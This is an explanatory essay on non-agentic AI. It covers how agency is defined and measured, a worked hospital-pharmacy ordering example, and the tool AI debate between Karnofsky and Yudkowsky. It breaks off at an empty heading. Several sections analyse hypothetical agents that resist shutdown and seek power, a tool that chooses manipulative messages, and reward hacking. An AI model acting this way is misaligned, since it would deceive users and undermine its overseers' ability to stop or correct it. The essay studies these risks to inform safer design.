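# Non-agentic AI: what it means, how such systems are bounded and interrupted, and how they differ from autonomous agents

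## Models, agents and the systems built around them

Non-agentic AI answers questions, makes predictions or explains data without pursuing goals of its own. AI safety researchers propose it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to bring about some result. The leading AI companies are building agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many researchers fear that a very capable agent with a badly chosen goal could escape human control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no aims in the world.

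Discussions of non-agentic AI also often describe systems as bounded or interruptible. A bounded system works within stated limits, such as a budget or a set of permitted actions. People can stop or redirect an interruptible system without it resisting. A system can have both properties and still have goals. A chess program, for example, plays to win, but it can act only on the board, and its owner can switch it off at any move.

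### How developers make a model

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights by comparing the model's outputs with a target and adjusting them so that later outputs come closer to it. The finished model is essentially a file of numbers, and it does nothing until a program gives it an input.

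Developers first train a model to imitate an immense quantity of text by predicting how each passage continues. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a "base model". Given the first half of a pharmacy memo, a base model will write a plausible second half. Developers usually then train it to imitate a smaller set of examples of the answers they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

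Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward. It may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Where a task has many steps, training aims to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

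where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In imitation, the training text provides the right answer before the model produces anything. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply the right answer, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the developers never intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

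A model can acquire goals from imitation as well as from reinforcement learning. People pursue goals and wrote most of the training text, so a model that predicts the text well can reproduce that pursuit. Bengio and colleagues trace the risk of unwanted goals to both methods.

### From an output to an effect

A language model on its own only outputs text. Users interact with a system, which combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access, content filters and connections to other applications. The scaffold is the ordinary code that controls when the model is called and how its outputs are used.

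The scaffold lets a model use tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or an email account. Its instructions to the model define a text format for requesting a tool. When an output contains a request in that format, the scaffold runs the matching program, pastes the result into the model's next input and calls the model again. This repeats until an output signals that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches some limit.

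*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language models as not particularly agentic on their own, but as parts that people can use to build a "language agent". A user states an objective, the model produces a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. On this account, much of the agency comes from combining the model with the software. Reinforcement learning on long tasks blurs this division because it can train the model itself to keep working towards an objective.

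An experiment with current models shows how much the effect of a model's output can depend on the scaffold. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) had models place the orders for every company in a simulated supply chain. Each simulated day, the code sent the model a description of one company's stock, backlog and incoming orders. The model replied in a fixed format with a whole number and a one-sentence reason, and the code turned the number into an order. In 11 of 6,640 replies, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then wrote a second, slightly lower number, but the code used the first. Code that used the second number would have placed a smaller order from the same text, and code that only displayed the number on a screen would have placed no order.

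Bengio and colleagues call the actions open to a system its affordances. Changing the scaffold can change these completely without altering a single weight.

### The classical rational agent

Philosophers and economists have an older and more exact picture of an agent, which comes from decision theory. The agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of a utility function u that gives each possible outcome a number. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

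EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action.

Suppose a buyer must decide whether to order extra stock of a drug that may run short. The numbers here are invented. The best outcome, with utility 1, is no shortage and no extra spending. Extra stock without a shortage has utility 0.9, because some money was wasted. A shortage has utility 0.8 with extra stock and 0 without it. If the chance of a shortage is 30%, ordering has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, and not ordering has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so the buyer should order. With these utilities, ordering is better whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds one in nine.

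A buyer who minds waste much more would leave the order unchanged given the same 30% figure, because the decision depends on preferences as well as probabilities. Non-agentic AI is conceivable because the two can be separated. A machine might supply the probabilities while people keep the utilities and make the choice.

Theorists represent a sequence of decisions as a tree that branches at each choice and each chance event. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice. Together with the tree, it determines a "lottery", a probability distribution over final outcomes, and the rational agent picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility. This framework places no restrictions on what the agent may want, but it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney, who uses the framework, calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the standard argument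 that any sufficiently optimised system must satisfy it.

### Why goals worry researchers

The central worry is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the four steps Omohundro identified: a goal-directed system has reason to become more efficient, to protect its goal from changes, to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown. Programmers don't need to build these in, because shutdown would stop a system's progress towards almost any goal, and money, energy and computing power help with nearly all goals. So an agent with a harmless-sounding task might still have a reason to resist people who try to switch it off.

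Tarsney proves a version of this. After shutdown an agent can influence nothing, so only one lottery is open to it. If it had survived, it could have got roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have had others to choose from. Adding options cannot make the best one worse, so someone who knows nothing about what an agent wants should expect it to choose survival more often than not. Tarsney also proves that this result has limits. Many real choices trade one kind of power for another, and no general ranking of "more power" can predict them all. The prediction is firmest for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

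Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this settles whether agents will seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation, since staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. These are good objections to the forecast that capable agents will seize power by default. They are weaker against the modest claim in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that shutting an agent down early lowers its chance of reaching any goal that takes time. That claim is close to a matter of logic, and the lower chance gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, though its other goals may outweigh that reason.

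Both sides are arguing about agents that have goals. The argument would not apply to a system with no goals about the world, which is the main appeal of building one.

### One model in a hospital pharmacy

*Can AI Help Predict Drug Shortages?* (Okafor, 2026) reports 227 active drug shortages in the United States at the end of June 2026, and a survey estimate that American hospitals spent about 20 million hours managing shortages in 2023, at a labour cost of nearly $900 million. Suppose a group of hospitals buys access to a general-purpose model to help with these shortages, and uses it for three jobs: forecasting, drafting and buying.

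In the forecasting job, the model estimates the chance that a given drug will run short next month, and the scaffold shows the number to a pharmacist. Specialised models already do something like this. *Predicting drug shortages using pharmacy data and machine learning* (Pall, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) used sales data from 22 Canadian pharmacies to sort drugs into four levels of shortage a month ahead, and was right 69% of the time. *Drug shortage in South Korea* (Roe, Ko and colleagues, 2026) predicted roughly how long a shortage would last, with 62% accuracy. Forecasts like these can help a pharmacist decide where to look first, but they still leave much to the pharmacist's judgement. Okafor adds that a national forecast is of little use to a particular hospital until someone compares it with that hospital's own stock and suppliers.

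A system that only displays a number can still have consequences. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a drug market with language models in the roles of regulator, manufacturers and hospital buyers. In the simulation, earlier warnings led to more stockpiling and did less to resolve shortages.

In the drafting job, the model writes purchase orders, and a pharmacist approves, changes or rejects each one. *Flowr* (2026) describes a similar system for supermarkets, in which an agent works out quantities, compares suppliers and drafts the orders. The drafts go to a human reviewer and, at the same time, to another agent that sends orders to suppliers. The reviewer controls what is ordered only if the second agent waits for approval before sending.

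In the buying job, the scaffold sends the model's orders straight to suppliers. The research firm Gartner already advises healthcare organisations to take a step in this direction by preparing for supply rooms where AI tracks stock and triggers replenishment (Gibson, 2026, *AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete*).

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafting with buying in a classroom ordering game played by 69 people. When the model recommended an order and the person decided, the average score was 0.534. When the model decided and the person could only offer guidance every four rounds, it was 0.464, close to the 0.482 the model scored with nobody involved. People helped by catching particular mistakes, such as a model's failure to notice that an order had gone missing. However, judgement is easier in a classroom game with one product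 at a time, and a pharmacist with three hundred drafts to approve in a morning may add less.

In Joo and colleagues' simulation, models bought stock for a supply chain without supervision. The researchers told them that there was a 50% chance that a typhoon would close a port, and later revised the figure to 70% or 30%. When the figure rose to 70%, a benchmark rule that added the expected shortage to its target stock ordered 14 extra units across the chain. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered 12.5 extra units, GPT-6.2 Sol 25.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 33.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 46.8. On average the warning raised costs in every chain that a model ran, although the rise was statistically significant only for the two Claude models. An ideal expected-utility maximiser could never lose on average from such a warning, because it could ignore it. Each simulated company saw only its own books, so the chain was not a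 single decision-maker, but the models clearly fell short of the classical rational agent, since they bought too much even with accurate probabilities.

The weights are identical in all three jobs, so the hospital group learns little about its risk from knowing which model it bought. It needs to know whether the system has goals. For example, a buyer that developers trained on rewards for full shelves might now favour full shelves in a way that the forecaster does not. The group also needs to know what limits the system, because a monthly spending cap limits the damage whether or not the system has goals. Finally, it needs to know whether its staff can stop the system. Switching off the buyer at noon does not cancel the morning's orders, and a buyer that favours full shelves may have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

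## What makes a system agentic or non-agentic

It is hard to settle whether the hospital group's buyer has goals, because researchers disagree about what having a goal means and "agentic" has two meanings.

### Two meanings of "non-agentic"

Software engineers mostly use "agentic" to describe how a system is built. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of agentic systems: they run for long periods and accumulate experience, decide when to act instead of only answering requests, pursue goals, and work in an open environment of tools, people and other agents. In practice, an agentic system is usually a model with a scaffold that lets it plan, use tools and react to the results in a loop. A model that answers one question at a time is non-agentic in this sense. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) distinguishes this technical term from agency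 in philosophy, which concerns the capacity to act intentionally.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, focus more on goals. For them, a non-agentic system is designed to have no goals about the world and usually has few ways to act on it. An agentic system, to a greater or lesser degree, chooses actions to bring about outcomes it favours.

A system can easily be agentic in one sense but not the other. A chess engine that receives a position and returns one move has no tools and no loop of planning and feedback, but its move is aimed at winning. A nightly script that uses a language model to read stock levels, look up suppliers' prices and file a summary has both tools and such a loop, but it may not favour any particular content in the summary.

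Autonomy is a separate property: the degree to which a system's outputs take effect without a human deciding that they should. The hospital's drafting and buying systems differ in autonomy even if their goals are identical. Researchers often conflate agency and autonomy. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only part of agency that its experiments vary.

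The argument that a capable system may resist shutdown starts from the system's goals, so it relies on the alignment sense of "agent". Stricter definitions can exclude systems to which the argument applies. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves "agent" for systems with five elements, including a standing intent and the ability to revise behaviour after feedback. A system that lacks one of these may still optimise, and safety researchers worry about powerful optimisers.

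### The three pillars

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the available actions. On their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent that person is. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others.

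Bengio and colleagues define a goal as something that breaks a symmetry, meaning that the agent prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. The rules of chess don't make winning better than losing for a chess program. A programmer could reverse one sign in the code and get an engine that plays to lose. The preference for winning is therefore an arbitrary choice, and Bengio and colleagues infer that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state to keep track of that choice. Prediction involves no such choice, because the data determine the right answer.

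They illustrate this with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a classifier estimates whether a drug will run short. Developers commonly train such models on log likelihood, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a certain kind of drug runs short in a fraction p of cases and the model gives it a probability q, the average score is

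p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true frequency. Now suppose the developers count shortages double. The average score becomes

2p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and the best report is q = 2p/(1 + p). For drugs that run short 30% of the time, the model now reports about 46%. Bengio and colleagues hold that the evenly weighted classifier is not goal-directed and that the doubly weighted one has a preference.

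The verdict on the weighted classifier seems doubtful by their own definition. The model overstates the risk of shortages, but that isn't a preference for more or fewer of them. Anyone who knows the weighting can recover the true risk p from the reported risk q, since p = q/(2 − q). The developers have built in a judgement that missing a shortage is a worse error than raising a false alarm. This starts to matter when something acts on the number. If the scaffold sends an alert whenever the reported risk exceeds 40%, the weighted model triggers it at a true risk of 25%, and the developers have then moved part of the pharmacist's utility function into the forecast.

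By the same reasoning, a base model is not goal-directed, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning typically make it goal-directed. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the research organisation LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, adds that even a base model often behaves like an agent when its input sets up a goal.

### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not, because it would still lie there if the pipe were wider.

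The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of cheese, and heading left gives it 0.30. An experimenter then changes one thing at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change. The mouse should switch to heading left if the cheese is now usually on the left, or if the ice now usually makes it slip the wrong way.

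A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse values in itself from what it values only as a means. The experimenter makes the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind can identify every decision and every goal in a system, but the proof assumes that agents always respond optimally, which few real systems do.

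A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, most systems that learn by reinforcement would develop a different policy if trained in a changed environment, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, would not adapt. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

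Language models complicate this because they can adapt without any change to their weights. Kenton and colleagues note that a human is an easy case partly because an experimenter can tell a person that the consequences have changed. Likewise, if a user tells a chat assistant with access to a supplier's website that the "confirm" button now cancels orders, the assistant will probably stop pressing it.

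Whether a system is agentic also depends on the source of its training signal. Some recommendation systems may push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues found that this remedy fails if developers build the user model from past data on how people responded to recommendations. A change in how people respond would then still change the system's policy, so by the causal definition the system would still be trying to influence them.

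### Goals as explanations

Another family of definitions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in treating something as an agent, with beliefs and desires, when this helps them predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" description is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly acts to achieve it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

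P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. If goals make the behaviour four times as probable as rules do, the system is an agent with probability 0.8. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, and a program weighs four possible goals against more than 100 trillion possible rules for reacting to the square ahead. Some of the paths turned out to fit a goal better, and others fitted a rule.

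On this account the thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more clearly agentic, even though it reacts to each position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

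Kenton and colleagues object that this method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple choices, because a description of a single move to the left or right is already so short that adding a goal cannot shorten it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of a probability. They choose a decision and an outcome that might be its goal. For each level of success at reaching that outcome, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then find the level that best predicts the real behaviour and subtract the score of pure guesswork. For a single decision with n possible actions, goal-directedness is the highest value, over all levels of success, of

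E[log P(action | goal) − log(1/n)]

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always heads for it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A thermostat that never makes a mistake would score the same for each on-or-off decision. In chess, a position with 30 legal moves allows a score of up to 3.4.

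MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so a shortage forecast that nobody reads scores zero for shortages. A forecast that pharmacists act on might not, since warnings changed how much buyers stockpiled in Cui and colleagues' simulation. But it would score highly only if the forecasts looked as if somebody had chosen them to raise or lower the number of shortages.

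The score depends heavily on which outcome the researcher picks. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little. If the researcher never considers the system's real goal, the score may be misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence. They tested the measure only in a small simulated grid, where scores fell as behaviour became more random. Scores also fell as the task became easier, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

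*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from ability. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. A model that can do each part of a job but does not apply those abilities to the whole job gets a low score. Most of the models it evaluated, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed, though newer models have since replaced them.

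*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and examines the underlying model's internal activity. The agent coped well when the researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also used probes, small models for interpreting a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. This approach is promising because a goal might be detectable inside a model before it shows in behaviour.

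Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent to act on beliefs and desires. They propose measuring agency by "empowerment", which is how much a system's choice of action can influence what it observes next. In a simulated T-shaped maze, this measure distinguished designs with zero, intermediate and high agency. But a system could have great influence and no preference about how to use it, so empowerment seems closer to a measure of what a system can do than of its goals.

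### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the three approaches to nine systems. Bengio, Kenton, Orseau and their colleagues judge some of these cases themselves, and the other entries follow from their definitions. The three hospital systems use the same model, so they share any goals that training gave it.

| System | Three pillars | Causal test of the finished system | Goal as explanation |
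|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A simple goal, almost no intelligence | Not an agent | Borderline |
| Chess engine | Goal-directed | An agent if it searches using the current rules, not if it is a frozen network | Agent |
| Classifier trained on log likelihood | Not goal-directed | Not an agent | Not an agent with respect to shortages |
| Classifier with one class weighted double | Has a preference | Not an agent | Not an agent with respect to shortages |
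| Raw language model | Not goal-directed | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |
| Chat assistant | Goal-directed | Often an agent, if told of the change | Often an agent |
| Hospital forecaster | Few affordances | An agent only if it would shade its forecasts to influence pharmacists | Same condition |
| Hospital drafter | More affordances, behind human approval | Probably an agent | Probably an agent |
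| Hospital buyer | Most affordances | Probably an agent | Probably an agent |

The frozen chess network shows most clearly why the approaches disagree. Its moves fit the goal of winning extremely well, but it would keep making the same moves even if the rules changed so that those moves lost. The causal test is the most relevant to the worry about shutdown, because a system that adapts to changed consequences might find a new way around an obstacle. A system with fixed habits will not, though it may still do harm.

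The causal test gives the same result for the drafter and the buyer, because a pharmacist's approval changes what happens to an order but not how the model chose it. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, models ordered more when the typhoon warning worsened, which is some evidence that models buying stock would pass. A hospital could check this more directly by telling the buyer that a supplier now delays large orders and seeing whether the buyer starts splitting them.

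### Is removing one pillar enough?

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues say more cautiously that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risk. This weaker claim is easier to defend because developers can rarely remove a pillar completely and the three are not independent.

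Removing a system's affordances, the ways it can act on the world, limits its influence but leaves any goals in place. A system with no outputs cannot affect anything, but it is also useless. Once a person reads its answers, it has some influence, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system sealed inside a test computer can act through its operators. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) shows that even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation as an agent, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation. That is harmless in itself, but if a model has acquired a goal, a hospital that connects it to an ordering page gives it a way to pursue that goal.

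Limiting intelligence works for thermostats and some specialised systems, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it cannot entirely eliminate the risks of agency and note that several narrow systems might collude. Intelligence also tends to create affordances, since a system good at persuasion or hacking has options its designers did not list.

Removing goal-directedness looks most attractive because it leaves the system's intelligence available for useful work. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a capable system with many affordances and no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular end. It could still cause an ordinary accident, such as ordering ten thousand vials by mistake, but their claim is about loss of control. The more serious problem is that someone else can give the system a goal.

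The claim is plausible if a pillar is completely absent, but much weaker if a little of it remains, because even a slight preference could matter a great deal in a system with enormous intelligence and access to everything. Bengio and colleagues' own design aims both to eliminate goals and to restrict affordances, and they describe this redundancy as essential.

### Agentic systems with non-agentic parts

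Suppose the hospital's forecaster is a pure predictor that can estimate the chance of a shortage for any order size. A programmer writes a short script that queries it for orders of 0, 100, 200 and 300 vials, then places the smallest order that brings the chance below 5%. The forecaster, which is the central component, still has no goals, and the script contains no knowledge about drugs, but together they choose orders to keep the shelves full. If suppliers began to ration large orders and the forecaster's predictions took this into account, the combined system would order differently, so it passes the causal test.

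An actor-critic system is a standard example from reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest. Training scores the critic only on accuracy, so higher rewards don't improve its score. Kenton and colleagues show that treating the pair as a single decision-maker reveals an incentive to influence the world. A reasonable-looking diagram that treats only the critic as a decision-maker wrongly implies that the system is not trying to do so.

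A scaffold also turns a base model into an agent when it gives the model a goal and carries out what the model writes. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could similarly turn their proposed Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it. The goal is in the prompt rather than the weights, and the loop that keeps restating it provides the persistent state that a goal requires.

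van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, describes a physical version. In a "self-driving" laboratory, a robot performs experiments and an algorithm uses the results to design the next ones, and the two can run for days or weeks without a human. In van Lier's terms the laboratory as a whole plays a more active part in research, but the algorithm does not carry out experiments itself.

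An agentic component can also be part of a process that people control. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) points out that clinicians may still use agentic AI as a supporting tool, much like conventional software that helps with clinical decisions. A product built on an agentic model is therefore not necessarily autonomous, and a developer's assurance that a model is non-agentic is weak evidence about the products built on it.

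### Critics of the concept

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure agency without first making arbitrary choices. They start from a standard list of conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. To apply these conditions to a thermostat, an observer has to decide whether it includes the heater, what counts as the cause of an action, and which changes in output count as adapting. The goal is the hardest condition to apply. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is optimal for a goal that gives every outcome a value of zero.

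*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) finds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

These are good arguments against treating agency as a fact about a machine in isolation, but they are less damaging to the practical tests, which give definite answers once someone has chosen the boundary and the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, exclude most trivial goals by scoring a system on its effects rather than its own actions. Safety is also a reason to prefer some boundaries and outcomes to others. The hospital should draw the boundary around everything that runs without a person's decision. The outcomes it cares about are its stock, its spending and its ability to switch the system off.

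Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject measuring agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social situations, not a quantity inside an individual, so it makes no sense to say that AI models are becoming "more agentic". They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. They also suspect that the language of agents is convenient for companies, which may use it to shift blame for harm from developers to the model.

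The study is evidence about how people use the concept, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to investigate. What the pharmacists call the buyer doesn't affect whether it splits its orders after a supplier changes its rules. The point about blame is stronger. None of these definitions gives a developer a reason to disclaim responsibility, and applying the causal one often leads back to the developer, since much of a simple system's goal-directedness comes from the people and the training that made it.

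In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) call the agency of current language models a facade. In their view, these systems have no goals apart from their prompts, and words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of what the network computes. They define non-agentic systems as tools that give no impression of agency. This definition is odd because a friendlier chat window could change how a system is classified without changing anything the system does.

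*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the concern that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency and mimicry counts as the real thing. This matters a lot for questions about moral responsibility or moral status, but less for safety, because a hospital purchasing system that only mimics agency can still spend the hospital's money.

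van Lier suggests treating objections to the word "agent" as standards that a good definition has to meet, which seems the right response to most of these critics. "This model is non-agentic" is too vague to test, because it leaves out where the system ends and which outcomes are in question. A hospital could test a more specific claim, for example that the forecaster and its scaffold, as installed, would not alter a forecast in order to change how much the pharmacists buy.

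## Tools, oracles, services and simulators

Researchers have proposed several kinds of non-agentic AI. Some have no means of carrying out their plans, some are confined to one task, and others are meant to have no goals of their own.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent a "Friendly" utility function, one that fits what people want. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 experts had checked the argument for its safety. He considered tool AI safer and thought the institute had ignored it.

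Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He describes a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and other actions that score well, while the agent executes A. Programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it.

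A tool for the hospital group might list several order sizes, with the cost and the chance of a shortage for each, and leave the choice to the pharmacist. It is not instructed to place an order, so the design restricts the program's affordances. Karnofsky thinks the design also removes goals. The program isn't told to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to deceive its user.

Karnofsky also answers some objections to tool AI. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting the data instead of doing so itself. If people use a tool to design better AI, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. A programmer might still build an agent to beat competitors to power, but someone that reckless probably wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either.

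### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that both of the tool's steps are much harder than they sound.

The first step is hard because no program can score every possible plan. Even Google Maps has to take shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the problem and inventing new software. A tool that could plan better than people in many fields would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less predictable than a route-finder. Its recommendations would depend on which plans its shortcuts found,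 as well as on P.

The second step is hard because people may not understand the answer. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check this by reading the sequence. The program could be made to favour plans that it can explain, but it would then have to predict how the user will respond to different explanations and choose between them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

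Two different searches are at issue here. A tool as Karnofsky describes it looks for the best action,

a* = argmax P(a)

and displays it by a fixed rule. The program in the suicide example looks for the best message,

m* = argmax E[P | the user reads m]

where E is the expected value, so it picks whatever words will lead the user to do what scores highest. Katja Grace explains why the difference matters in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), one of a series of notes for a reading group. Suppose the aim is to make paperclips. In a search over plans, one that makes a great many paperclips but sounds appalling will outrank a persuasive plan that makes fewer. The user may still miss a hidden catch, but the program has not designed the plan to hide it.

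Karnofsky made a similar argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, proposing that fixed procedures without a utility function should print the plan and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky responded that any plan has countless effects, so a program needs a way to identify the ones people care about. A plan to free up computer storage might delete everyone's music, and a program with no information about the value of music might not report this. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software routinely overcomes such problems. Drivers can read Google Maps, for example, even though it does not think like a driver. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple for the comparison to hold. Even the program that won a Netflix competition for predicting film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were already hard to explain.

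Later AI looks more like what Yudkowsky expected on this point. A neural network has no line of code where the scoring ends and the display begins, so programmers cannot simply replace one second step with another. Developers also train chat models on people's ratings of the messages themselves, which pushes the models some way towards the second search. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, raised the related worry that a tool might shape its list of plans around how people will react to it, and concluded that tools would be only slightly safer than agents. That seems right for a tool that chooses its messages by their effects, but too pessimistic for one that applies a fixed rule.

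The two also disagreed about whether tools are the natural way to build software. Karnofsky thought that nearly all programs could run as tools. Yudkowsky answered that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without human approval, because getting human advice usually isn't worth the effort. The writer Gwern Branwen later expanded this economic point into a longer argument against tool AI.

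### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

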